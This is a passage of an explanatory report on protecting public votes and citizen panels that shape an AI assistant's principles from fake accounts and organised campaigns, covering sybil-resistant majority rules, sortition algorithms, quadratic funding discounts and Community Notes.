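A rule can be both safe and live only if the honest people who vote outnumber the fakes by more than two to one. If fakes make up a share s of all accounts, turnout among honest people must therefore exceed 2s/(1 − s).

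| Fake share of all accounts | Majority needed at full turnout | Honest support needed if all fakes oppose | Honest turnout needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 51% | 2% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% | 11% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% | 22% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% | 86% |

The last column assumes that the honest people who vote are typical of those who don't. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, prove that no rule can work with a lower turnout under this assumption. They also consider the case without it, where everyone who stayed away might have preferred the status quo. The change then needs 55,000 votes however few people take part, made up of 45,000 honest "yes" votes and an allowance for 10,000 fakes. Honest turnout has to exceed 61%, and again no rule can work with less.

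The true requirement is probably between 22% and 61%. People who vote on how an assistant discusses elections tend to care about the subject, and an association can raise turnout among its members. But turnout in many online votes is below 22%. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible voters took part. At that turnout, a rule can be both safe and live only if fewer than about 3.6% of accounts are fake, even if the voters are typical.

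Delegation can help when turnout is low. Meir and colleagues show that the limit for choosing a point on a scale returns to almost one third, whatever the turnout, if each absent person's vote goes to the active voter with the closest opinion and the active honest voters are a random sample. They acknowledge that such delegation may be unrealistic. It also concentrates influence, since an account that votes for 5,000 absent people is far more useful to a campaign than an ordinary one.

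### Several options, or a number

With three or more options, a safe rule can require one option to win (1 + s)/2 of all votes and keep the status quo otherwise. If voters split evenly between three new wordings of a principle, the old wording survives even if nobody voted for it. Letting voters rank the options reduces this problem. Shahaf and colleagues describe a ranked version that adopts an option if, in head-to-head comparisons, it wins the required majority against the status quo and against every other option that also beats the status quo.

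They also give a rule for updating a number, such as the setting in the running example. If the median answer is above the current setting, the operator removes the highest answers, up to a share s of the total, in case they are all fake. The operator then takes the median of the remaining answers and adopts it only if it is still above the current setting. If the first median is below the current setting, the operator removes the lowest answers instead and adopts the new median only if it is still below.

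Suppose the current setting is −0.5, a tenth of the accounts are fake, and honest answers follow the earlier bell curve around −0.1. If all the fakes enter 1, the operator removes exactly those answers and the new setting is −0.1, the honest median. If they all enter −1, the operator removes 10,000 honest answers by mistake and the new setting is about −0.16. The new setting can stop short of the honest median but never moves past it.

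### When people disagree about the status quo

Favouring the status quo is a problem when the status quo is what people disagree about. Suppose 1,000 fakes join the slightly smaller camp, at 0.8, in the earlier example with two camps. The setting stays where it was before the vote, whether that was −0.8, 0 or 0.8. The update rule prevents the sudden jump that the ordinary median allows, but the company's original choice then decides the outcome. A company could change the setting shortly before a vote, and the rule would preserve the new setting.

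Shapiro and Talmon (2017) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that voters should always be able to reject every proposal and keep the status quo, because otherwise whoever writes the ballot can rule out that option. They apply this even to a country writing its first constitution, where the ballot should include having no constitution.

This is a good reason to put the status quo on the ballot, but not to give it a head start of 10,000 votes. The head start is meant to protect against fakes, but fakes can defend the status quo too. If 10,000 fakes vote no under simple majority voting, "yes" still wins if it leads by more than 10,000 among honest voters. Under the safe rule, it must lead by more than 20,000. The head start therefore doubles the blocking power of a campaign that favors the current setting.

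A new assistant has no earlier setting to fall back on. It also can't go without a setting, the way a group can go without a constitution, because an assistant that never gives opinions is already at one end of the scale. Shahaf and colleagues say they have no answer for choosing a number for the first time, which is why their rule only updates an existing one.

The safe rule makes sense when a bad change would do more harm than a delay, such as when the proposal is to remove a safety principle. If both would be equally harmful, an operator would do better to treat a lead smaller than the number of fakes as inconclusive and look for better evidence, rather than declare the status quo the winner.

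### Rules under which extra accounts never help

A safe majority depends on an upper limit on s, which an operator may not have. A *false-name-proof* rule needs no such limit, because no voter can gain by casting extra votes under it, even if accounts are free.

Under majority voting, one person who prefers A to B can beat two who prefer B by opening two more accounts, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. They also note that the online election of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" sold additional votes, even though anyone could get another vote for less money by using a different email address.

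In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every false-name-proof rule that treats all options alike and never makes a voter worse off for taking part. With two options, the most responsive of these rules elects an option if all the votes are for it and otherwise flips a coin, even when the vote is 99,999 to 1.

To see why, suppose A and B each have one vote and A then gets another. If the new vote raised A's chance of winning, A's first supporter would have a reason to open a second account. If it lowered A's chance, a real second supporter would do better not to vote. A rule that avoids both problems must therefore leave A's chance unchanged. The same is true of every later vote, so 99,999 to 1 must give the same result as 1 to 1, and a rule that treats both options alike can only flip a coin.

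With more than two options, the best such rule draws two of them at random and applies the same test to that pair.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider a weaker requirement that covers only extra votes identical to the voter's first. They prove that no rule without randomness can meet even this requirement while treating all options alike and never punishing people for voting.

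Giving up equal treatment of the options doesn't help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a result by Fioravanti and Massó for votes on a set of items, where each person's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others pass. If the rule is also strategyproof and allows every possible set to win, each item must either pass with a single "yes" vote or require unanimity. In a vote on 50 proposed principles, any one account could then either add or block each principle, depending on which rule applies to it.

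### When each extra account costs something

These results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that a person's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. If both options have at least one vote, the most responsive false-name-proof rule gives the leading option a chance of winning of

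1/2 + c × lead,

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises the chance by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs.

Suppose an account costs 50 cents and winning is worth $50 to each voter. Then c is 0.01, and a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. If 100,000 people voted by tossing coins, the lead would be under 50 only about one time in eight, and the less popular option would win about 3% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer prove that the chance of electing the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

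But the operator has to set c based on whoever cares most about the result. If winning is worth $1 million to one sponsor, c falls to 0.0000005, and a lead of 20,000 votes raises the chance of winning only to 51%.

Voters can also share the cost of extra accounts. If x supporters split the cost c of one more vote, each pays c/x, so that vote must not raise their chance of winning by more than c/x. In a large electorate, the leading option's chance is then only about 1/2 + c × ln(larger count/smaller count), which depends on the ratio of the two counts, not on the size of the lead. The table applies each version to a vote of 60,000 to 40,000.

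| Cost of an extra account | Chance that the larger side wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| 1% of the value of winning, voters act alone | 100% |
| 0.00005% of the value of winning, voters act alone | 51% |
| 1% of the value of winning, supporters share the cost | 50.4% |
| 10% of the value of winning, supporters share the cost | 54% |

Wagman and Conitzer find that with shared costs and c at 0.1, the majority's choice loses at least 40% of the time in large electorates whenever its support is below two thirds. A voting rule can therefore stay close to majority rule while protecting against a single cheat, but not while protecting against a group that pools its money.

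Bulk discounts weaken the rule too. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, consider accounts that get cheaper the more a person buys. As long as the total cost stays below half the value of winning, the leading option's chance of winning is 1/2 plus the difference between the total costs of the two vote counts. If someone who has bought 40,000 accounts can get another 20,000 for almost nothing, the leading option in a vote of 60,000 to 40,000 again has a chance close to 1/2.

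An operator can also make extra accounts less useful by checking some voters' identities after the vote. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) describes a scheme that tests whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discards some of the votes if they did not. The aim is to check as few people as possible while leaving nobody with a reason to open a second account.

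## Selecting participants by lottery instead of open sign-up

The voting rules in the last section worked poorly when turnout was low, because a campaign's members always vote and most other people don't. An operator can avoid part of this problem by choosing participants at random instead of relying on whoever turns up.

### Why open sign-up rewards mobilization

Suppose the company serves ten million people and invites anyone interested to help decide how its assistant behaves. An association asks its 10,000 members to sign up, and all of them do, along with 10,000 other people. The association's members then supply half the input. Cutting the cap on each account's influence to a hundredth of its original level doesn't change that share, because everyone's influence shrinks equally.

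If the company instead draws 1,000 of the ten million people at random and all 1,000 take part, the association would get one seat on average. The chance that it gets more than five is about one in 1,700.

Public bodies have tried both open sign-up and lotteries for AI policy. California opened its digital democracy programme to every resident in May 2026, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Snohomish County in Washington state used a lottery. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the 40 residents selected spent three weekends on the county's own use of AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

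### When most people refuse the invitation

The estimate of one seat assumes that everyone accepts. If campaign members always accept and other people accept with probability r, a campaign that makes up a share a of the population gets a share

a/(a + (1 − a)r)

of the seats. With a at 0.1% and r at 5%, that is about 2%, or 20 seats out of 1,000. The table shows how the result depends on r.

| How people join | Share of the input from 10,000 campaign members | Members needed for half the input |
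|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up, 10,000 other volunteers | 50% | 10,000 |
| Lottery, everyone accepts | 0.1% | 5 million |
| Lottery, 25% of others accept | 0.4% | 2 million |
| Lottery, 5% of others accept | 2% | about 480,000 |
| Lottery, 1% of others accept | 9% | about 100,000 |

Even when very few invitees accept, the lottery is much harder to capture than open sign-up. Persuading more ordinary people to accept, for instance by paying them for their time, also protects against campaigns.

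The list the company draws from matters just as much. A list of accounts can include fake ones, which wouldn't appear on a population register. Suppose the company draws from the 100,000 accounts in the running example, of which 1,000 are fake. If all the fakes accept but only 5% of the honest users do, the fakes get about 17% of the seats. A lottery over accounts still needs identity checks.

Refusals can skew a panel even without a campaign. According to OpenAI, some teams in its earlier grant programme for democratic input found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

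### What a small panel costs

A panel of 1,000 is less accurate than a full vote. If the population splits 52 to 48, the minority side gets a majority on the panel by chance about 10% of the time. On a panel of 40, that happens about 34% of the time, and another 12% of panels tie. A small panel should therefore require much more than a bare majority.

Each member also becomes a better target for bribery. One of 1,000 panel members can move the average by up to 0.002, a hundred times as much as one of 100,000 accounts. A sponsor who bribes ten members to enter 1 instead of −0.1 raises the average by 0.011. In the earlier example, the same shift required 1,000 fake accounts.

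The sponsor has to find those ten people first. Before the draw, nobody knows who they will be, and the company can keep their names secret until the panel has decided. Drawing a new panel for each decision helps too, because a sponsor can't reuse the same members on 50 principles the way a firm can reuse its accounts.

### How quotas reward misreporting

Citizens' assemblies are panels of randomly chosen people who study an issue and recommend a policy. Organizers usually use quotas to correct for people declining to take part. They invite a large random sample, ask those who accept for details such as age, education and opinions, and then draw a panel with set numbers from each group.

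*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how quotas reward lying. Suppose a ten-person panel on climate policy must have eight people who are more concerned about climate change and two who are less concerned, to match the population. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned, proportions taken from a real assembly. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance.

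A coalition can win more seats if only some of its members lie about their views. If 20 of the more concerned volunteers work together and all tell the truth, they can expect 1.67 seats. If six of them claim to be less concerned, the expected total rises to 2.44, and those six take an average of 1.2 of the two seats meant for the other side. If all 20 joined the smaller, less concerned group, the coalition would gain no seats overall, because its members would mostly compete with each other.

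The organizers can check volunteers' ages but not their opinions. No selection rule can completely remove the incentive to falsely claim membership in a group that volunteers less often than others, because filling that group's quota requires giving its members a better chance of selection.

### Selection rules that limit the gain

The selection rule still makes a large difference. *Leximin*, which many assemblies use, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This is fair to volunteers from crowded groups, but Flanigan and colleagues proved that a single volunteer can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by lying.

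In rough outline, the construction uses a panel that must be half graduates and half city residents. Most volunteers are rural graduates, a few are urban graduates or rural non-graduates, and none are urban non-graduates. Choosing a rural graduate upsets both quotas, and only an urban non-graduate could restore the balance, so rural graduates have no chance of selection. If one of them falsely claims to be an urban non-graduate, leximin can give the other rural graduates a chance, but the liar's chance must equal all of theirs combined. Leximin raises their tiny chances until the liar's reaches 100%.

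In the worst case, a coalition of c liars can capture c extra seats for a group, as long as c is less than half the panel.

*Minimax* takes the opposite approach and makes the highest chance of selection as low as possible. With n volunteers, k seats and a coalition of c people, any member's chance can rise by at most a constant times k/n, and the coalition can shift at most a constant times ck/n seats between groups. No rule in the class that Flanigan and colleagues studied can guarantee lower limits, apart from constant factors. These limits hold only if the coalition stays below a certain share of the volunteers and the honest volunteers are reasonably varied.

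Doubling the number of volunteers therefore halves the limit for a coalition of fixed size. But if the coalition always makes up 10% of the volunteers, ck/n stays at a tenth of the panel. As with averages, the guarantee weakens as the coalition's share grows.

Flanigan and colleagues also tested the rules on data from eight real selections, with one volunteer lying at a time. One obvious strategy, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm, is to claim the most underrepresented value of every characteristic. Leximin remained highly vulnerable to this even when the researchers copied the list of volunteers many times to simulate a larger pool. Under Minimax, the gain from the best lie about a single characteristic fell quickly as the pool grew. However, Minimax gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection in each of the eight cases.

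Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, designed a compromise called *Goldilocks*. In its main version, it minimizes

highest chance/average chance + average chance/lowest chance.

The first ratio penalizes the high selection chances that liars exploit, and the second penalizes leaving people out. If every combination of characteristics has many volunteers, a coalition of c people can raise a member's chance by at most √c/n, ignoring constant factors. In real data, Goldilocks's lowest chance was close to Leximin's and its highest was close to Minimax's, which makes it a better default than either.

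A newer rule, from *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), is easier to explain to the public. It gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. In principle, an organizer could do this by drawing groups of volunteers at random until one met every quota. That would take far too long, but the paper's algorithm gets the same result and worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The paper proves that the rule's resistance to misreporting improves at the best possible rate as the number of volunteers grows. The rule also makes the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes bribery before the draw harder, but it spreads chances less evenly among volunteers than Leximin does.

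None of these rules affects a campaign whose members describe themselves honestly and always accept. Those members would keep their 2% of the seats in the earlier example, or more if they belonged to groups that rarely volunteer.

Flanigan and colleagues recommend recruiting more volunteers and dropping quotas for characteristics that strongly affect who volunteers. The extra volunteers have to come from more random invitations, because opening the pool to anyone would let the campaign add its supporters again. Without the quota on climate concern, however, the panel of ten would probably have at most one member who is less concerned about the climate.

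### How Anthropic recruited the public

AI companies that asked the public about model behaviour have mostly recruited people to match the population or to cover a wide range of backgrounds, rather than using a true lottery or open sign-up.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which members of the public wrote principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools could not match on race, and a screening question removed people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

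Participants voted on statements using Polis, an online discussion tool, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries. Polis sorted participants into two groups, putting people who voted similarly together. The researchers then scored each statement by *group-aware consensus*, which is the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other that agreed. Every statement used in the model's constitution, its list of principles, scored at least 0.723.

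An association couldn't directly send its members to take part. Merging similar statements also made it useless to submit the same idea a hundred times. But people who answer a company's surveys have presumably signed up to do so, and patient organizers could have their members sign up too.

Such a campaign could have blocked a principle much more easily than it could have added one. Each statement received an average of about 139 of the 38,252 votes. The smaller group held roughly a third of the participants, so it cast about 46 of those 139. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.81, and six more "disagree" votes in the smaller group are enough to push it below the 0.723 threshold. Raising a statement to that threshold from 50% agreement in both groups takes around 320 more "agree" votes.

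This scoring gives a minority far more power than a majority vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If a campaign's members voted so distinctively that Polis put them in a group of their own, they could veto any statement by not agreeing with it.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The first model showed less social bias and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

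### How OpenAI recruited the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge possible chatbot responses. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the US. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

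This design gave a campaign few ways to influence the result. OpenAI chose the people, the prompts and the responses, limited how much each person could contribute, and could reject any proposal. But this control also made the outcome depend on OpenAI's choices. *Feedback Gerrymandering* showed earlier how much a collector can change a result just by deciding who judges what, and a lottery doesn't prevent that if the collector runs it.

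In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* used criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 to 10, such as whether a response should give both sides of an argument. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. About 17 people worked on each prompt. If 2% of participants had belonged to a campaign and OpenAI had assigned prompts at random, about 29% of prompts would have had at least one campaign member.

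The full version of the scoring can give one participant as much influence as a group. A criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one participant writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10. A criterion that 16 people give an average rating of 5 has the same weight, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A second, shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. It still relies on average ratings, so an operator would need to set a minimum number of raters before using either version as a capped vote.

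Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. A fresh sample is a useful check on any panel, because a campaign that captured the first sample would have to capture the second too.

### Larger surveys and company constitutions

Anthropic (2026) has since surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. A sample that large nearly eliminates chance variation but doesn't reduce a campaign's share of the answers. The survey also measured opinion rather than asking people to write rules for a model.

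The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 came from inside the company. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that such a document leaves Anthropic to decide questions that belong to the public. If a panel has no power, neither an organized campaign nor anyone else can use it to influence the model. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments, so the companies would at least not control the draw.

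### Do lotteries silence the people who care most?

In a lottery for a panel of 1,000, someone who has spent years campaigning for chatbots that work well for disabled people has the same one-in-10,000 chance of a seat as someone who has never thought about the subject. Open sign-up lets the campaigner take part, and campaigners often know things that other people don't. Huang and colleagues themselves note that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognize the harm.

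Defenders of lotteries can reply that turnout under open sign-up reflects free time and organization as well as concern. A carer who works nights may be just as concerned as the association's members but never see the invitation. A lottery also limits who votes but not who may speak. Citizens' assemblies hear from experts before they decide, and they can hear from campaigners too. A company could let anyone propose principles and submit arguments, then have a randomly chosen panel vote on the principles, so that the association would have to persuade the panel instead of outnumbering other participants.

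This reply works well for questions that affect everyone, such as how readily the assistant offers opinions, but less well when a decision mainly affects a small group. If 1,000 of the ten million users depend on a feature, there is a 90% chance that the panel will include none of them, and a sympathetic panel may still misunderstand what they need. In that case, the company should draw the panel from the people affected. Asking users whether they belong to that group would again reward misreporting, so it would be safer to draw from accounts that used the feature before the company announced the panel.

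## Reducing the weight of input that looks coordinated

A lottery limits how many of a campaign's members take part, but those who are selected count as much as anyone else. An operator who wants to keep sign-up open can instead use a correlation discount, which gives less weight to people who seem linked or tend to agree. The most developed discounts come from quadratic funding, a scheme for dividing money between projects, and can also be applied to votes.

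### How quadratic funding works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, consider a sponsor who wants to support projects that benefit many people, such as free software, but doesn't know which ones people value. People donate to the projects they like, and the sponsor adds enough money to bring each project's total to

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where cᵢ is the donation from person i. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

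Without a sponsor, people give too little to such projects because each donor pays the full cost of a donation but gets only a small part of the benefit. Buterin and colleagues prove that the formula corrects this exactly if everyone decides alone, cares only about their own benefit and ignores where the subsidy comes from.

Each extra dollar from one person adds less to the subsidy. Suppose one of the 100 donors gives $4 instead of $1. The square root of that donation rises from 1 to 2, and the subsidy rises by $198, or $66 for each extra dollar. Going from $4 to $9 adds another $198, or only about $40 for each extra dollar. But if all 100 donors give $4, the project gets $40,000, and the sponsor still pays $99 for every dollar donated. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) states that, in general, the subsidy grows with the square root of one person's donation,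 but in direct proportion to the donations of a group that acts together.

Fake accounts exploit the same gap. Because sponsors have limited money, Buterin and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, which could pay a project 10% of the quadratic amount plus 90% of the donations. Someone who poses as 20 people and gives $1 from each account to their own project pays in $20 and gets back $40 from the quadratic part. Buterin and colleagues conclude that this fraud needs more than ten accounts to make a profit, but they leave out the 90% of donations that the project also receives. With that included, the 20 accounts bring in $58, and even two accounts make a profit, since they pay in $2 and get back $2.20.

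A group of real people is less stable. In another of their examples, 100 members give $1,000 each to a project that splits its money among them. The project receives $1 million, so each member profits by $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from contributing. The scheme therefore depends on trust, like the earlier vote trade among five people.

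Groups can also distort the result without any fraud. Miller and colleagues prove that if people care about their friends' benefit as well as their own, the formula gives projects too much. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits a single person with many friends, who donate out of kindness. As the number of friends grows, the whole subsidy goes to the second project.

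This happened to some extent at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and similar projects. Each funding round there has a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit it, so a larger subsidy for one project leaves less for the others. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied two rounds and found that when project teams donated to other projects, those projects donated back at least 20% of the time. Some of these exchanges may have been deals, and others may have happened because the developers liked each other's work.

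### Collusion in quadratic voting

Quadratic funding grew out of quadratic voting, in which people buy votes on a question and v votes cost v². One person pays 10,000 for 100 votes, while 100 people who buy one vote each pay 100 in total.

A coalition also has a reason to buy more votes. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) shows that a group of M people who act in their common interest buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately. Suppose each of 100 people would buy one vote if acting alone. Once they count the benefit to the other 99, each vote is worth 100 times as much to them, so each person buys 100 and the group has 10,000 votes instead of 100. As in quadratic funding, the group's power grows with the square of its size.

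Weyl estimated how large a coalition would have to be to do real damage in a vote like California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. The answer depends heavily on what people know and whether members keep their promises:

- Three to seven of the most intense opponents would be enough if nobody expected them and they all kept to the deal.
- If each member could back out, the coalition would need nearly 100.
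- If other voters knew that such a group might exist and bought more votes in response, it would need roughly 1,000.

Weyl approximated these numbers and did not fully prove the results behind them. Even so, the first number is alarming for a state with millions of voters.

An operator would probably give each account the same budget of credits instead of selling votes for money. This removes the largest gain, because a member who spends every credit on one question can't buy more votes on it. But members can still trade votes across questions. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. If each spends half their budget on the other's project, both projects get √2 times as many votes as before. The same calculation gives a factor of √k for k voters with k different favourites,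 so a coalition of 100 could get each member's favourite ten times as many votes.

Coalitions can also save credits without changing any totals, as Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*. If one member casts three votes for a proposal and another casts two against it, they spend 13 credits for a combined effect of one vote. They could get the same effect for one credit and spend the other 12 elsewhere. To deter such deals, Georgescu and colleagues recommend a secret ballot.

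### Limiting what each pair can draw

Vitalik Buterin later proposed a discount in an online post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. It starts from the fact that the quadratic subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds

2 × √(cᵢ × cⱼ).

With 100 donors of $1 there are 4,950 pairs, each worth $2, which gives the $9,900 from before.

Buterin's version works in three steps.

1. For each pair, calculate √(cᵢ × cⱼ) for every project that both people support, and add up the results. Call the total T.
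2. Multiply that pair's share of every subsidy by M/(M + T), where M is an amount that the operator chooses.
3. Add up the reduced shares for each project.

The more two people give to the same projects, the less the sponsor pays for each further dollar they give together. Across all projects, a pair can draw 2MT/(M + T), which is always less than 2M. If M is $1, two people who each put $10,000 into a fake project get a subsidy of just under $2, compared with $20,000 under the original formula.

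For a coalition of k accounts, the limit is k(k − 1)M. With M again at $1, this is $90 for ten accounts, $9,900 for 100 and $999,000 for 1,000. The rule therefore stops a small group with a lot of money, but it protects less against a large group because the limit grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Buterin suggests that M could be smaller for accounts with weaker identity checks, which would help if many of the 1,000 are fake.

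The discount also applies to honest people. If 100 strangers give $1 each to one project and nothing else, the subsidy is $4,950 instead of $9,900. If each of them also gives $1 to each of nine other projects, the subsidy falls to $900 per project, whether they planned it together or just have the same taste. A commenter on the post also pointed out a way around the rule. Instead of supporting the same project themselves, two conspirators can each persuade different members of the public to donate, and the rule has no basis for linking those donors.

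### Counting groups instead of people

Miller and colleagues developed *connection-oriented quadratic funding* (CO-QF) for Gitcoin. It takes account of people's group memberships and subsidizes a project only when the project has supporters in at least two groups.

For each pair of groups g and h, the method adds up the donations from people in g but not in h and, separately, those from people in h but not in g. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root, and adds the result to the subsidy. It counts each pair twice, once in each order. Someone who belongs to several groups has a weight in each, and the weights add up to 1, so joining more groups doesn't make a donation count for more overall.

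Suppose 100 people again give $1 each. If they all belong to one group, there is no second group to pair it with, and the subsidy is zero. If they belong to two separate groups of 50, the pair is counted in both orders. Each order adds √(50 × 50), or $50, so the subsidy is $100. The table shows other ways to divide them.

| How the 100 donors divide | Quadratic funding | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $9,900 | $0 |
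| Groups of 99 and 1 | $9,900 | about $20 |
| Two groups of 50 | $9,900 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $9,900 | $900 |
| 100 groups of one | $9,900 | $9,900 |

When each person is the only member of their group, CO-QF is the same as quadratic funding. The amounts in the first few rows look tiny, but Gitcoin scales all subsidies to fit the pool, so only the ratios between projects matter.

Miller and colleagues explain how to use the method for votes. The operator treats credits as donations, adds the subsidy, and takes the square root of the total. A hundred people who spend one credit each then have 100 votes if they all belong to different groups, about 14 if they form two groups of 50, and 10 if they form a single group. By the same formula, an association with 1,000 members would count as about 32 people.

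All of this depends on the list of groups. A firm could use its departments and a city its neighbourhoods, but Gitcoin knew little about its donors. It first looked at public blockchain records of events people had attended and organizations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any such records. It then tried grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported. Colluders could easily defeat this by each adding small donations to a different set of other projects. With 20 projects in a round, more than 500,000 sets include the project they want to promote, so each colluder could be placed in a separate group.

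In the version Gitcoin adopted, each project is a group, and donors belong to the groups of all the projects they support, in proportion to how much they gave to each. A small donation elsewhere now gives a donor only a small weight in another group. Under this formula, donors who support only one project add nothing to its subsidy. They belong only to that project's group, so when the method pairs it with another group, that group contains no donations from them. A campaign whose members give to nothing else therefore gets no subsidy, and an honest newcomer who gives to a single project adds nothing to its subsidy either.

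To look diverse, a campaign has to give real money to other projects. Suppose each of its 100 accounts gives $1 to the campaign's project, and half also give $1 to project A while the other half give $1 to project B. The subsidy is then $50 before scaling, but half of the campaign's money has gone to A and B. If the campaign also owns A and B, it loses nothing, so an operator still has to check who is behind each project.

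### Why the first version failed

Miller and colleagues first designed a method with a stronger guarantee against large groups. If all members of a group raised their donations together, the subsidy would grow only with the square root of the increase, as it does for one person. Their second and final method, which Gitcoin adopted, doesn't guarantee this when groups overlap, because members of one group may also belong to two others and so raise the sums on both sides of that pair.

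The first version dealt with this by taking an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor shared any group with someone on the other side of the pair. This would have worked well if few people had such links, but their groups overlapped so much that the method took the extra root of every donation. A $10,000 donation counts 100 times as much as a $1 donation under ordinary quadratic funding, but only ten times as much with the extra root.

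A rule that discounts every link has little left to measure in a community where almost everyone is linked to everyone else. The results were therefore very even, and Gitcoin's staff, the people who ran its rounds and the projects complained that they couldn't see how the method favoured good projects. Miller and colleagues base their account of these complaints on casual conversations, because they conducted no interviews about the first version.

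### The evidence from Gitcoin

Gitcoin has hosted 38 funding rounds since it introduced CO-QF in late 2023, and they gave away about $4.5 million. Of these, 32 used CO-QF, either alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding, and gave away about $4 million. Miller and colleagues report that 89% of rounds adopted the method, but 32 of 38 is 84%, and 89% matches those rounds' share of the money.

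The people who run a round can choose its method, so these numbers show that they preferred the new one. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight of them, none employed by Gitcoin. Six said ordinary quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest. All eight thought CO-QF divided the money better. But four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because projects gained less by recruiting donors and a donation no longer always raised the subsidy.

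One interviewee described the error that matters most for an influence cap. Donors supported the same projects because they had independently watched them succeed, and the method reduced their weight because it can't distinguish independent agreement from coordination.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 people in five groups of five who donate to a single project and care about each other to varying degrees. In every setting, CO-QF came at least as close to the best level of funding as ordinary quadratic funding did, even when the groups matched people's real loyalties poorly. But the groups were fixed, so nobody could fake a membership, and no other project competed for the money. The simulation supports the claim that CO-QF corrects for friendship, but how it would hold up against a determined campaign is still unknown. One of the three authors worked part-time for Gitcoin during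 some of the research.

### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a similar idea on a much larger scale and doesn't need a list of groups. Users write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses the same core method.

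The system learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's. Viewpoints are single numbers, which in practice mostly reflect political leaning. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which X normally requires to be above 0.40. Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.

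For any one note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus μ and the raters' generosity, is the note's score.

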